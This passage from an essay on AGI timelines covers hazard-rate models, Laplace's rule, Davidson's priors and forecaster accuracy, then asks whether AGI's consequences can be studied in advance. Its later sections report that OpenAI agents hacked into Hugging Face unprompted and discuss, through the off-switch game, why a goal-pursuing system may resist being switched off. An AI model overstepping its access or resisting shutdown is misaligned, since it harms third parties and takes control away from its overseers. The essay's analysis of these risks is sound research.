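The history of AI gives conflicting evidence on this point. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in efficiency to many small changes, the kind of progress that hill climbing could make. But Gundlach and colleagues traced a large share of the gains to the transformer, which makes Ord's doubt more serious. The transformer was still a much smaller departure from earlier work than connectionism was.

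The best evidence against Ord comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

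If the rate of progress stayed at twice its old level, ten years of progress would take five, which is a large but limited change and not yet an explosion. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The acceleration has come mostly from AI assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This fits Ord's view that models can speed up hill climbing without supplying the rare ideas.

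The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. He may be right about those forecasts, but METR's estimate doesn't depend on them. An agent that often fails at tasks that take a day can still save a lot of time for a researcher who knows when to step in.

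AI could therefore speed up a breakthrough without having the idea itself. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's researchers can now try out some experimental tools in a day instead of several. Somebody with an unusual proposal could learn much sooner whether it works. If a large company found that such a proposal worked, thousands of its agents could start developing the idea at once, and the public might not hear about it. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, partly because it might show other developers how to go faster. A company with the same worry would have good reason not to publish a theory of AGI, so the public might never see the advance sign that Deutsch describes.

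## How likely is an unknown discovery in any given year?

If a company could make the missing discovery and keep it secret, planners can't rely on advance warning, so they need to estimate how likely the discovery is. The natural measure is the *hazard rate*, the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. Insurers calculate hazard rates for death from the records of millions of lives. Nobody has such records for the invention of AGI, so any estimate depends on how many steps we think remain and how much we infer from seventy years of research without success.

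### One step or twenty

Suppose that a single idea is missing and that it is as likely to come in one year as in any other. Let μ be the average wait in years. If we divide the next *t* years into *n* short intervals, the chance of no discovery in any one of them is about 1 − *t*/(*n*μ), and the chance of none in all of them is that number to the power *n*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−*t*/μ), so the chance of a discovery within *t* years is

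*P*(by *t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/μ).

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson used a mean of two centuries as an example. This fits estimates he had collected from AI researchers he knew, who typically said that their fields had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. At that pace the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years. With μ = 200, the chance is about 0.5 per cent for the next year and

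1 − e^(−5/200) ≈ 2.5 per cent

for the next five. Hanson accepted that half a per cent a year would be high enough to justify work in advance. But he thought the figure was too high, because it assumes that AGI arrives in one lump.

Now suppose that *k* equal steps remain, that each must follow the one before, and that each takes μ/*k* years on average. The mean wait is still μ. In *t* years, researchers would complete *x* = *kt*/μ steps on average, and AGI arrives only if they complete at least *k*. The probability of that is

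*P*(by *t*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!).

The table applies this to Hanson's 200 years. The last column assumes that research goes twice as fast, which cuts the mean wait to 100 years.

| Steps remaining | Average time per step | Chance of AGI within five years | Chance at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 100 years | 0.12% | 0.47% |
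| 20 | 10 years | about 10^(−25) | about 10^(−19) |

If twenty steps remain, researchers would have to do two centuries of work in five years, and their chance of doing so is negligible even at twice the pace. So if AI speeds up research, as METR's estimates suggest it already has, the near-term danger of a surprise grows mainly if few steps remain. The date also becomes more predictable when the work is spread over more steps, because the standard deviation of the wait is μ/√*k*. Hanson told AI Impacts that without lumps the wait might differ from its mean by only 10 per cent, which would require about 100 steps.

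Nobody should believe a probability of 10^(−25), though, because nobody can be that sure that twenty steps remain. Take someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to one step, 20 per cent to two and 70 per cent to twenty. Their chance of AGI within five years is

0.10 × 2.5% + 0.20 × 0.12% + 0.70 × 10^(−25) ≈ 0.27 per cent.

About nine tenths of the estimated probability of a discovery over a short period comes from the case in which one idea is enough, even though that case is judged unlikely. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how likely we think it is that one idea is enough. Evidence that technology usually advances in many small steps lowers the estimate only in proportion to how much it lowers our confidence in that case.

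This calculation also assumes that a single remaining step would be expected to take 200 years. Someone who expects twenty steps of ten years each, but suspects they have miscounted, should keep the step length at ten years. If only one such step were left, the chance of AGI within five years would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent. Giving that possibility even a 5 per cent probability would add 2 percentage points to the five-year estimate, nearly as much as Hanson's figure for the extreme case.

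Hanson answered that experienced researchers know roughly how far they have to go, and that "we can roughly guess that we're not almost there". That was a fair reading of expert opinion in 2019, but researchers' estimates have proved unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. If a year of news can change the estimates that much, they can't be a precise measure of how many steps remain.

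Some people try to estimate the probability without any such measure. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that anyone reasonably uncertain should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years. This is a modest proposal, since it corresponds to a mean wait of about 500 years in the one-step model. A commenter replied that superintelligence could come in any of a great many decades, so each should get a very small probability. But that treats all decades alike, and superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI than it was in the 1930s.

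### Laplace's rule

Another approach starts from the record of failure. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, his method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*. Before any trials, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. After *n* failures, each value has a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*, since low values of *p* make a run of failures less surprising. The average value of *p* is then

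∫*p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the result in terms of imaginary trials. It is as if we had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began, and then used the fraction of successes.

People usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 years without AGI. The chance for the next year is therefore 1/72, or 1.4 per cent. If that year also fails, the next has a chance of 1/73, and so on. The chance of no AGI in ten years is

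71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

so the chance that it arrives is 10/81, or about 12 per cent.

Unlike the one-step model with a known mean, Laplace's rule gives a hazard rate that falls with every year of failure, because each failure is evidence that the problem is harder than we thought. But the rule is absurdly optimistic at the start. It would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Counting months instead of years as trials raises the second figure to 99 per cent. After seventy years the choice of unit hardly matters, since monthly trials give a 12.5 per cent chance for the next decade, but the excessive optimism at the start still inflates the result.

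### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson kept Laplace's basic method but replaced its arbitrary starting assumptions with rough evidence from history. He defined AGI as a computer program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

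The most important change is to the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year. If this is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*),

where *v* sets how stubbornly we hold on to the first estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case with *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Davidson also mostly uses *v* = 1 but puts *N* between 100 and 1,000, with a central value of 300. With 70 failures, the central value gives 1/370 for the next year, or 0.27 per cent, and about 2.6 per cent for the next ten years. That is less than a quarter of Laplace's figure.

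Davidson chose *N* by comparing AGI with several kinds of past achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific and engineering fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he lowered his estimate to a 25 per cent chance of success within a century, which corresponds to *N* = 300. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he thought the first-year chance of AGI should be below 1/130. Well-known mathematical conjectures had been resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, but he considered this the least informative comparison.

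At the historical rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians should solve about 0.3 of any 100 open conjectures in six months. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in six months of 2026. The two lists of problems aren't the same, but the second rate is about a hundred times the first. The increase came from a change in how people do mathematics, which couldn't have been predicted from the long, steady record of slow progress.

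The choice of starting date changes the estimate less than one might expect. Davidson considered 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, reasoning that we can learn little from earlier failures because nobody had adequate machines. With *N* = 300, this raised the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. He also tried 5000 BC, since people have always wanted to automate their work. Once he gave ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly then, the estimate fell only to about 3 per cent. If we expected a task to take centuries, some decades of failure should change our estimate only a little. Seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the near future therefore has to argue that it always looked extremely hard, and can't rely on how long people have been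 trying.

The definition of a trial makes more difference. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1 per cent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, or a 1 per cent increase in the computing power behind the largest system. If that computing power grows fourfold in a year, the year contains about 139 trials, because 1.01^139 ≈ 4. A year of rapid growth therefore contains many more trials than a year of slow growth. The central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent using calendar years, 8 per cent using researchers' time and 15 per cent using computing power. After weighing all three, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson settled on 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the probability of its arriving by 2036 would fall to 4.6 per cent, or about 0.4 per cent a year.

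He checked whether a model with several steps would give a very different answer. When AGI required ten steps in sequence, it was much less likely in the first decades, but after about 50 years its yearly chance rose above that of the simple model. This is because someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived doesn't know how many steps people have completed, and perhaps only one remains. The table of Hanson's example doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because there we knew that all the steps were still ahead.

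A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the whole approach useless, because no event in the history of AI counts as a "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. This is a fair criticism of the term, but it applies less well to the method, because the probability can be restated as a forecast of how long success will take. With *v* = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years, and someone in 1956 could have had an opinion about that without identifying a first trial.

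A more serious weakness is that the method leaves out everything we know about how AI is progressing. Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission makes such estimates too low. The method includes the fact that AGI has not arrived, but not that machines now prove famous theorems and do a good deal of paid professional work.

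The method also needs a clear definition of success, which is now disputed. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia have declared that AGI has been achieved, but Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Hassabis, called this premature. If the executives are right, there is nothing left to estimate. Even if Legg is right and every year so far counts as a failure, treating those years as identical ignores the systems' steady progress toward AGI.

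### Forecasts in late 2026

People who do use the evidence of progress give much higher figures. According to CNA, Legg was comfortable in September with a 50 per cent chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, meaning a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In late November he gave a provisional estimate of 65 per cent.

Hassabis's estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have changed quickly. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May, and two or three years in October. He has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously, so his public remarks may not be pure forecasts. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, contrasts the May estimate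 with a January interview at Davos, in which Hassabis said that an AGI would have to be able to create a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and control a body as well as people do, and that existing systems were nowhere near this. Marcus agrees with the January assessment and expects no AGI this decade.

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord collected several other forecasts and added his own. One is from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Another is from Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions.

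| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | A system with the typical range of human cognitive abilities | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with all human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus | AI that passes a fixed set of tests, some of which involve robotics | About five years |
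| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Median 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, economist and AI forecaster | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Different definitions explain only some of this spread. Ord's date is for a much bigger event than Legg's, but Hassabis has one of the most demanding definitions in the table and one of the earliest dates. Erdil's date is the latest, even though his condition leaves out great art, new physics and everything that requires a body.

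The Metaculus forecast has moved furthest. Within about five years, the expected wait fell from roughly 50 years to five. If the early forecast had been right, it should have fallen by only about five years. In the one-step model, where the median wait is μ × ln 2, the actual drop corresponds to a tenfold rise in the hazard rate, from 1.4 to 13 per cent a year. Such a large revision means the forecasters were badly wrong either at the beginning or now.

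### How good have forecasters been?

Recent evidence suggests they were wrong at the beginning. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, as did the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

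Todd checks his own forecasts in the same way. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He had also predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts in a survey with the year-end results. Respondents expected a best score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7. They were also about right on a test of AI research and fairly close on software engineering. They underestimated computer use, predicting 60 per cent when the result was 72.6, and were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. So forecasters can predict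 benchmark scores a year ahead reasonably well. The large errors were in forecasts over the longer period, which included the rapid progress of 2026.

The earliest dates for AGI aren't necessarily the best ones. Neither Todd nor Epoch AI scored forecasts of AGI itself, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has too few resolved forecasts to show who is well calibrated. Todd and Epoch AI also measured progress along a path that companies were already following, and someone who can accurately extrapolate that progress may still be unable to predict a new idea. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, observes in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that scientists and engineers have been much better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when a breakthrough will make it possible. MIRI would be surprised if superintelligence were more than twenty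 years away, but it expects the date to stay uncertain until superintelligence is imminent or already exists.

### The case for a wide distribution

Ord thinks the usual argument between "short" and "long" timelines is a mistake, and that nearly everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree. To be confident in a narrow range, we would have to think that the many who disagree with us, some with expertise we lack, are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than we do.

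His other reason is that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon, and the most likely year in his distribution is 2028. But he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will have arrived by then, and a 10 per cent chance that it is more than about 25 years away. Ord imagines a policy maker summing this up as having no idea when AGI will arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, gave distributions for when remote work would be automated. Their medians were very different, but the distributions overlapped a great deal. Since then, Kokotajlo's has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

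A wide distribution still has definite implications for the near term. Ord gives about a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within three years, 20 per cent within five, 50 per cent by 2038 and 90 per cent within a century. If the chance of arrival by one date is *P*₁, and by a date *m* years later it is *P*₂, the average yearly chance in between is

1 − [(1 − *P*₂)/(1 − *P*₁)]^(1/*m*).

This comes to about 3.5 per cent a year for the first three years, just under 6 for the next two, 6.5 from then until 2038, and 1.8 after that. The rate rises while known methods are improving. It falls later because, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the 2040s, we will have learned that it is harder than it looked. When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2026, Ord's median was still 2038, though he could not rule out that transformative AI would arrive within nine months, or that some company had already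 built it in secret.

The argument from disagreement is weaker if the experts share a bias. Averaging many opinions cancels errors that point in different directions, but most of the forecasts that Todd scored were wrong in the same direction. If the same people still underestimate the pace of progress, their combined distribution is centred too late, however wide it is. Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from different definitions, and pooling forecasts of different events produces a distribution that is too wide for any one of them. Neither point does much to justify a narrow forecast, because we don't know whether the forecasters' old bias has survived their large revisions, and the possibility of an undiscovered idea adds uncertainty at both ends. AGI could arrive decades later than the trends suggest if it needs such an idea, or earlier if somebody has the idea soon.

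Even the more cautious estimates of when advanced AI will arrive are now fairly short. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, titled "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short". Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign of it coming within 30 years and thought it might not come this century. Now short means within about five years, and many people who defend long timelines say 10 or 20, which used to count as short. A median of 20 years corresponds to 3.4 per cent a year in the one-step model, about seven times the rate Hanson thought high enough to act on.

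### The share that belongs to an unknown idea

All of these forecasts cover AGI by any route, including the scaling of existing designs. When the yearly chances are small, the chances for separate routes roughly add up, so the total is

(chance through known methods) + (chance through an undiscovered idea).

People who disagree about how likely AGI is in the near term can still agree that the chance of an unknown discovery leading to it is about 1 per cent a year. Someone might accept Ord's near-term estimate of 3.5 per cent a year for AGI and attribute 30 per cent of that chance to an idea nobody has had yet. Someone more confident in language models might give AGI a 10 per cent chance next year but attribute only a tenth of that to a new idea. A critic who thinks language models can never lead to AGI might give it a 1 per cent chance and attribute all of that to a new idea.

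The shares are guesses, and different guesses could easily change the result by a factor of three or four. Davidson's method, which ignores recent progress, gives about 0.4 per cent a year for all routes together, which supports a lower figure, though the faster pace of research supports a higher one. At 1 per cent a year, the chance is about 5 per cent over five years and 10 per cent over ten.

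## Can the consequences be studied before the design is known?

Someone who gives an unknown discovery a 5 per cent chance of producing AGI within five years may still see no use in studying the consequences. Nobody knows what the discovery would be, and its consequences may depend on the details. Sceptics have made several arguments against studying them now, some much more convincing than others.

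### The argument from unknown design

In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb imagines a Stone Age thinker who has to forecast the future for the tribe. The forecast will miss nearly everything important unless it includes the wheel, but anyone who can describe a wheel already knows how to build one. Taleb only wants forecasters to be humble. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi uses a similar argument to conclude that there is no rational basis for concern about AI that is smarter than people. She says nobody can list the operations a machine would need to carry out to build such an AI, because anybody who could would have built it already.

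In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) objects that this argument would apply to every technology that doesn't exist yet. Economists who forecast growth are mostly forecasting the effects of future inventions, so by the same reasoning their work would have no rational basis. He also recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, one day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons, although nobody had built one.

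That answers Hattiangadi well, but the 1939 letter is weaker evidence against a careful sceptic. By then physicists had split uranium atoms and measured the energy released, so Einstein and Szilard understood the mechanism even though they had no design for a bomb.

Hanson is a careful sceptic. He accepts that people often analyse failures that never happen. The engineers of a nuclear plant try to go through everything that could go wrong, and every pair of things that could go wrong together. A plant with 1,000 important parts has

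1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

such pairs, and the engineers can't start on them without a list of the parts. Hanson told AI Impacts that this kind of work almost never starts from an abstract description. With most technologies people don't even need it, because things go wrong often and on a small scale. Engineers can learn from car crashes because there are many of them and each kills only a few people.

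He also asks us to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They knew no nuclear physics and had no computers, and a field they founded would have had nothing concrete to work on for more than nine centuries.

They could have worked out more than Hanson suggests, though. If a medieval king had been told that two rulers would each have a weapon that could destroy the other's cities within an hour, he might well have seen that neither would dare to strike first, because rulers of his time exchanged hostages to keep the peace. The strategist Thomas Schelling later described nuclear deterrence as a modern version of that practice. But the king could not have worked out how to tell a missile launch from a radar fault. He would also have had no reason to think about this weapon instead of a thousand other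 imaginary ones, which is the most convincing part of Hanson's example. That part is less convincing for AGI, because companies are openly trying to build it and can describe what they want it to do.

Predicting a technology's consequences may depend more on a good theory than on a finished design. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, describes how physicists checked before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 whether the explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They could trust their calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparably reliable theory of intelligence. People who study AGI in advance have to rely on economics and the theory of rational choice, which give much less precise predictions than physics.

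### Making an uninvented machine safe

According to NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*, LeCun told the BBC that worrying about the safety of human-level AI is like asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, but engineers later made it extremely reliable. Gizmodo reports a similar remark to the *Financial Times* about regulating jet airlines before jets existed. LeCun makes the comparison most fully in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, where he says that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but that designing a reliable one takes expertise, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering.

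So LeCun accepts that people can identify problems early but denies that they can solve them early, and the history of jets mostly supports him. The first jet airliner, the Comet, entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two of them broke up in the air after repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked their fuselages. Engineers had known about metal fatigue since railway axles began to fail in the nineteenth century, but they misjudged the danger in the Comet.

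CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous* reports that LeCun said regulating jet airlines would have been absurd in the mid-1920s. But in 1926, the United States passed a law requiring the government to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Lawmakers didn't need to know what kind of engine future aircraft would have to write these rules, and regulators were still using the same basic approach when jets arrived.

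LeCun's views on AI risk have hardly changed in ten years. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a half-joking post in which LeCun wrote that robots could take over the world only after many stupid engineering mistakes, which he compared to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. In October 2026, he told an audience in Seoul that AI develops gradually and that, with proper safety standards, building it is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

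These are also predictions about machines that nobody has designed. If our ignorance of the design prevents us from predicting that AGI will be dangerous, it also prevents LeCun from predicting that engineers will make it safe. The writer Freddie deBoer has a similar problem in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. He refuses to take any prediction about AI's consequences seriously and wants to see only what AI does now. But he defines scepticism as the view that such predictions are very unlikely to come true, which is also a prediction, and he offers to bet on the next three years.

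Hanson kept his view after the first successful chatbots. The forum post *While I've written on this many times before* quotes him as expecting the transition to take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal AIs whose goals differ from their makers'. He added that chatbots were very unlike the systems people fear, which would improve themselves, act on their own and hide their intentions. AI systems are now closer to that description. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no person had told them to. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's reply that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them and that the barriers meant to contain them were badly designed.

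### "If and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a different objection in his 2007 paper "If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics". He argued that ethicists writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement often begin with a possibility and end by treating it as a fact. For example, somebody reasonably says that if we ever learned to stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Soon, people who doubt that the treatment is possible are accused of letting others die. Nordmann also thought that society has only a limited amount of ethical concern, and that using it on imaginary problems leaves less for real ones.

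Writing about AI often has this fault. A statement like "if AGI arrives soon, it could replace most workers" easily turns into a discussion of what to do with the workers AGI will replace. The problem gets worse as authors add conditions. Suppose a scenario depends on five assumptions, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is

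0.8^5 ≈ 33 per cent,

so the scenario is more likely to be wrong than right, although each step looked safe. A vivid and detailed story usually needs more assumptions than a vague one, so the stories that feel most real are often the least likely.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Early study is unreliable, but waiting until the technology exists is also unsatisfactory, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the rest of society has adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, nobody in 1900 could have foreseen all the effects of mass car ownership, and by 1960 people had built suburbs where it was hard to live without a car.

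Byrnes makes a similar point about AGI in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*. If researchers could show that a line of work still decades from success led to a dangerous type of AGI, the world might agree to take another route. Once working code is on the internet, such an agreement becomes almost impossible. He adds that even slow progress could leave too little time. If building AGI takes *N* years and learning to make it safe takes *N* + 5, people will have five years of increasingly serious accidents that they don't know how to prevent.

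A single discovery would make Collingridge's dilemma worse. With cars, people had decades when they could see some of the effects and still change course. If somebody finds the missing idea and existing computers can run it at once, that period might last only months for AGI.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, since he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis, for example, can keep enough doctors practised in diagnosis to manage without it. Its managers can see the value of this without knowing how the AI works. The advice is harder to follow if the system can copy itself or if competitors have already given up the alternative.

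### Which questions depend on the design?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes a position between Hanson's and his critics'. It argues that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to predict electricity or computers. The same distinction applies to AGI, because some questions about its consequences require much more knowledge than others.

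| What we would have to know | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| That machines can do human work cheaply | What happens to wages? |
| That the system pursues goals | Will it let people switch it off? |
| How the system learns | Does a safety test stay valid after release? |
| The code and the computers it runs on | Can a hacker make this system reveal a password? |

**Wages.** If a machine can do an hour of a person's work for *c* dollars, an employer who doesn't care whether a person or a machine does it won't pay the person more than *c*. If machines can do every task at that price, nobody can escape the limit by changing jobs. This is true whether the machine is a language model, a simulated brain or something nobody has imagined. The exceptions are jobs in which customers want a human, perhaps including acting and the priesthood.

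The result can be very different if even a few tasks remain. Suppose producing anything requires every task in fixed proportions, and machines take over the tasks that used to fill a share *s* of working time. If people move to the remaining tasks, output can grow by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *s*).

Automating half of the work would at most double output, and automating 90 per cent would raise it at most tenfold. The remaining tasks would limit output, so the people who could do them might earn much more than before. The economist Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, calls these tasks weak links. He thinks they could delay rapid growth for decades, but that growth might exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automated nearly all of them. American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years.

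In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable. They could be wrong about the economics, but knowing the design of AGI would not improve their forecast much.

Cheap machine labour would also affect who has power. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so rulers need some cooperation from both. If machines could replace them, ordinary people would lose some of their influence over rulers. We can conclude this without knowing the design, but we can't tell who would gain, because that depends on who owns the machines and how many owners compete.

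Hanson's own argument about power doesn't depend on knowing the design either. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he argues that AIs will mostly help and harm people through existing roles, such as employer, landlord or soldier, and that competition and liability insurance will limit the harm as they do now. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars, the firm would quickly notice and replace the AI. As in his grant proposal, he is willing to forecast the consequences of AGI early and objects only to designing controls.

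**Switching it off.** A system that chooses actions according to how well they serve a goal usually has a reason to stay on, because it can't pursue the goal after somebody has turned it off. This doesn't require a survival instinct. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how uncertainty could remove the incentive to resist. Suppose a machine wants to do what a person wants, but is unsure whether a plan would help. It gives a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If the machine simply goes ahead, the expected value is

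0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it lets the person decide, and the person stops only the bad plan, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. The result applies to any architecture, but it assumes that the machine has this goal and that the person can recognise a bad plan. If the person makes enough mistakes, the machine does better by ignoring the person.

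The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that we can learn much from talking about "more intelligent" systems in general. He argues that every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. His reply shows that we can compare abilities without knowing the mechanism, but it doesn't establish whether the later model will have goals of its own, which the argument about off switches depends on.

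**Safety tests.** A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so its developers can test the same model that people will use. An AGI that kept learning after release would gradually become a different system from the one they had tested. Even without knowing how it learned, we can conclude that one test before release wouldn't be enough. Developers would have to repeat the tests or restrict what the system could learn. To decide whether to test it every day or every year, they would need to know the learning method and how quickly it changes behaviour.

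**Passwords.** Hanson is clearly right about questions like this one, because nobody can find the weak point in a system that doesn't exist. The Hugging Face break-in also belongs here, if LeCun's account of it is correct. Researchers could have predicted years earlier that an agent might complete a task by a route its makers hadn't intended, but not which gap in which barrier it would use.

### Research that assumes a design

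When a question does depend on the design, researchers can assume one and study its consequences. In his reply to Hanson, for example, Byrnes asks how people could make an AGI safe if it were trained by methods like today's reinforcement learning, or if it learned the way a human brain does. He also lists questions that depend less on the design, such as how to write an exact specification for an AGI that does only a limited task or obeys social norms, and whether to build AGIs that act on their own or only tools that answer questions. Another is which of the 12 possible futures described by the physicist Max Tegmark people would prefer. Byrnes agrees with Hanson that there will be far more work to do when people know what they are building, but he doesn't think this makes the earlier work useless.

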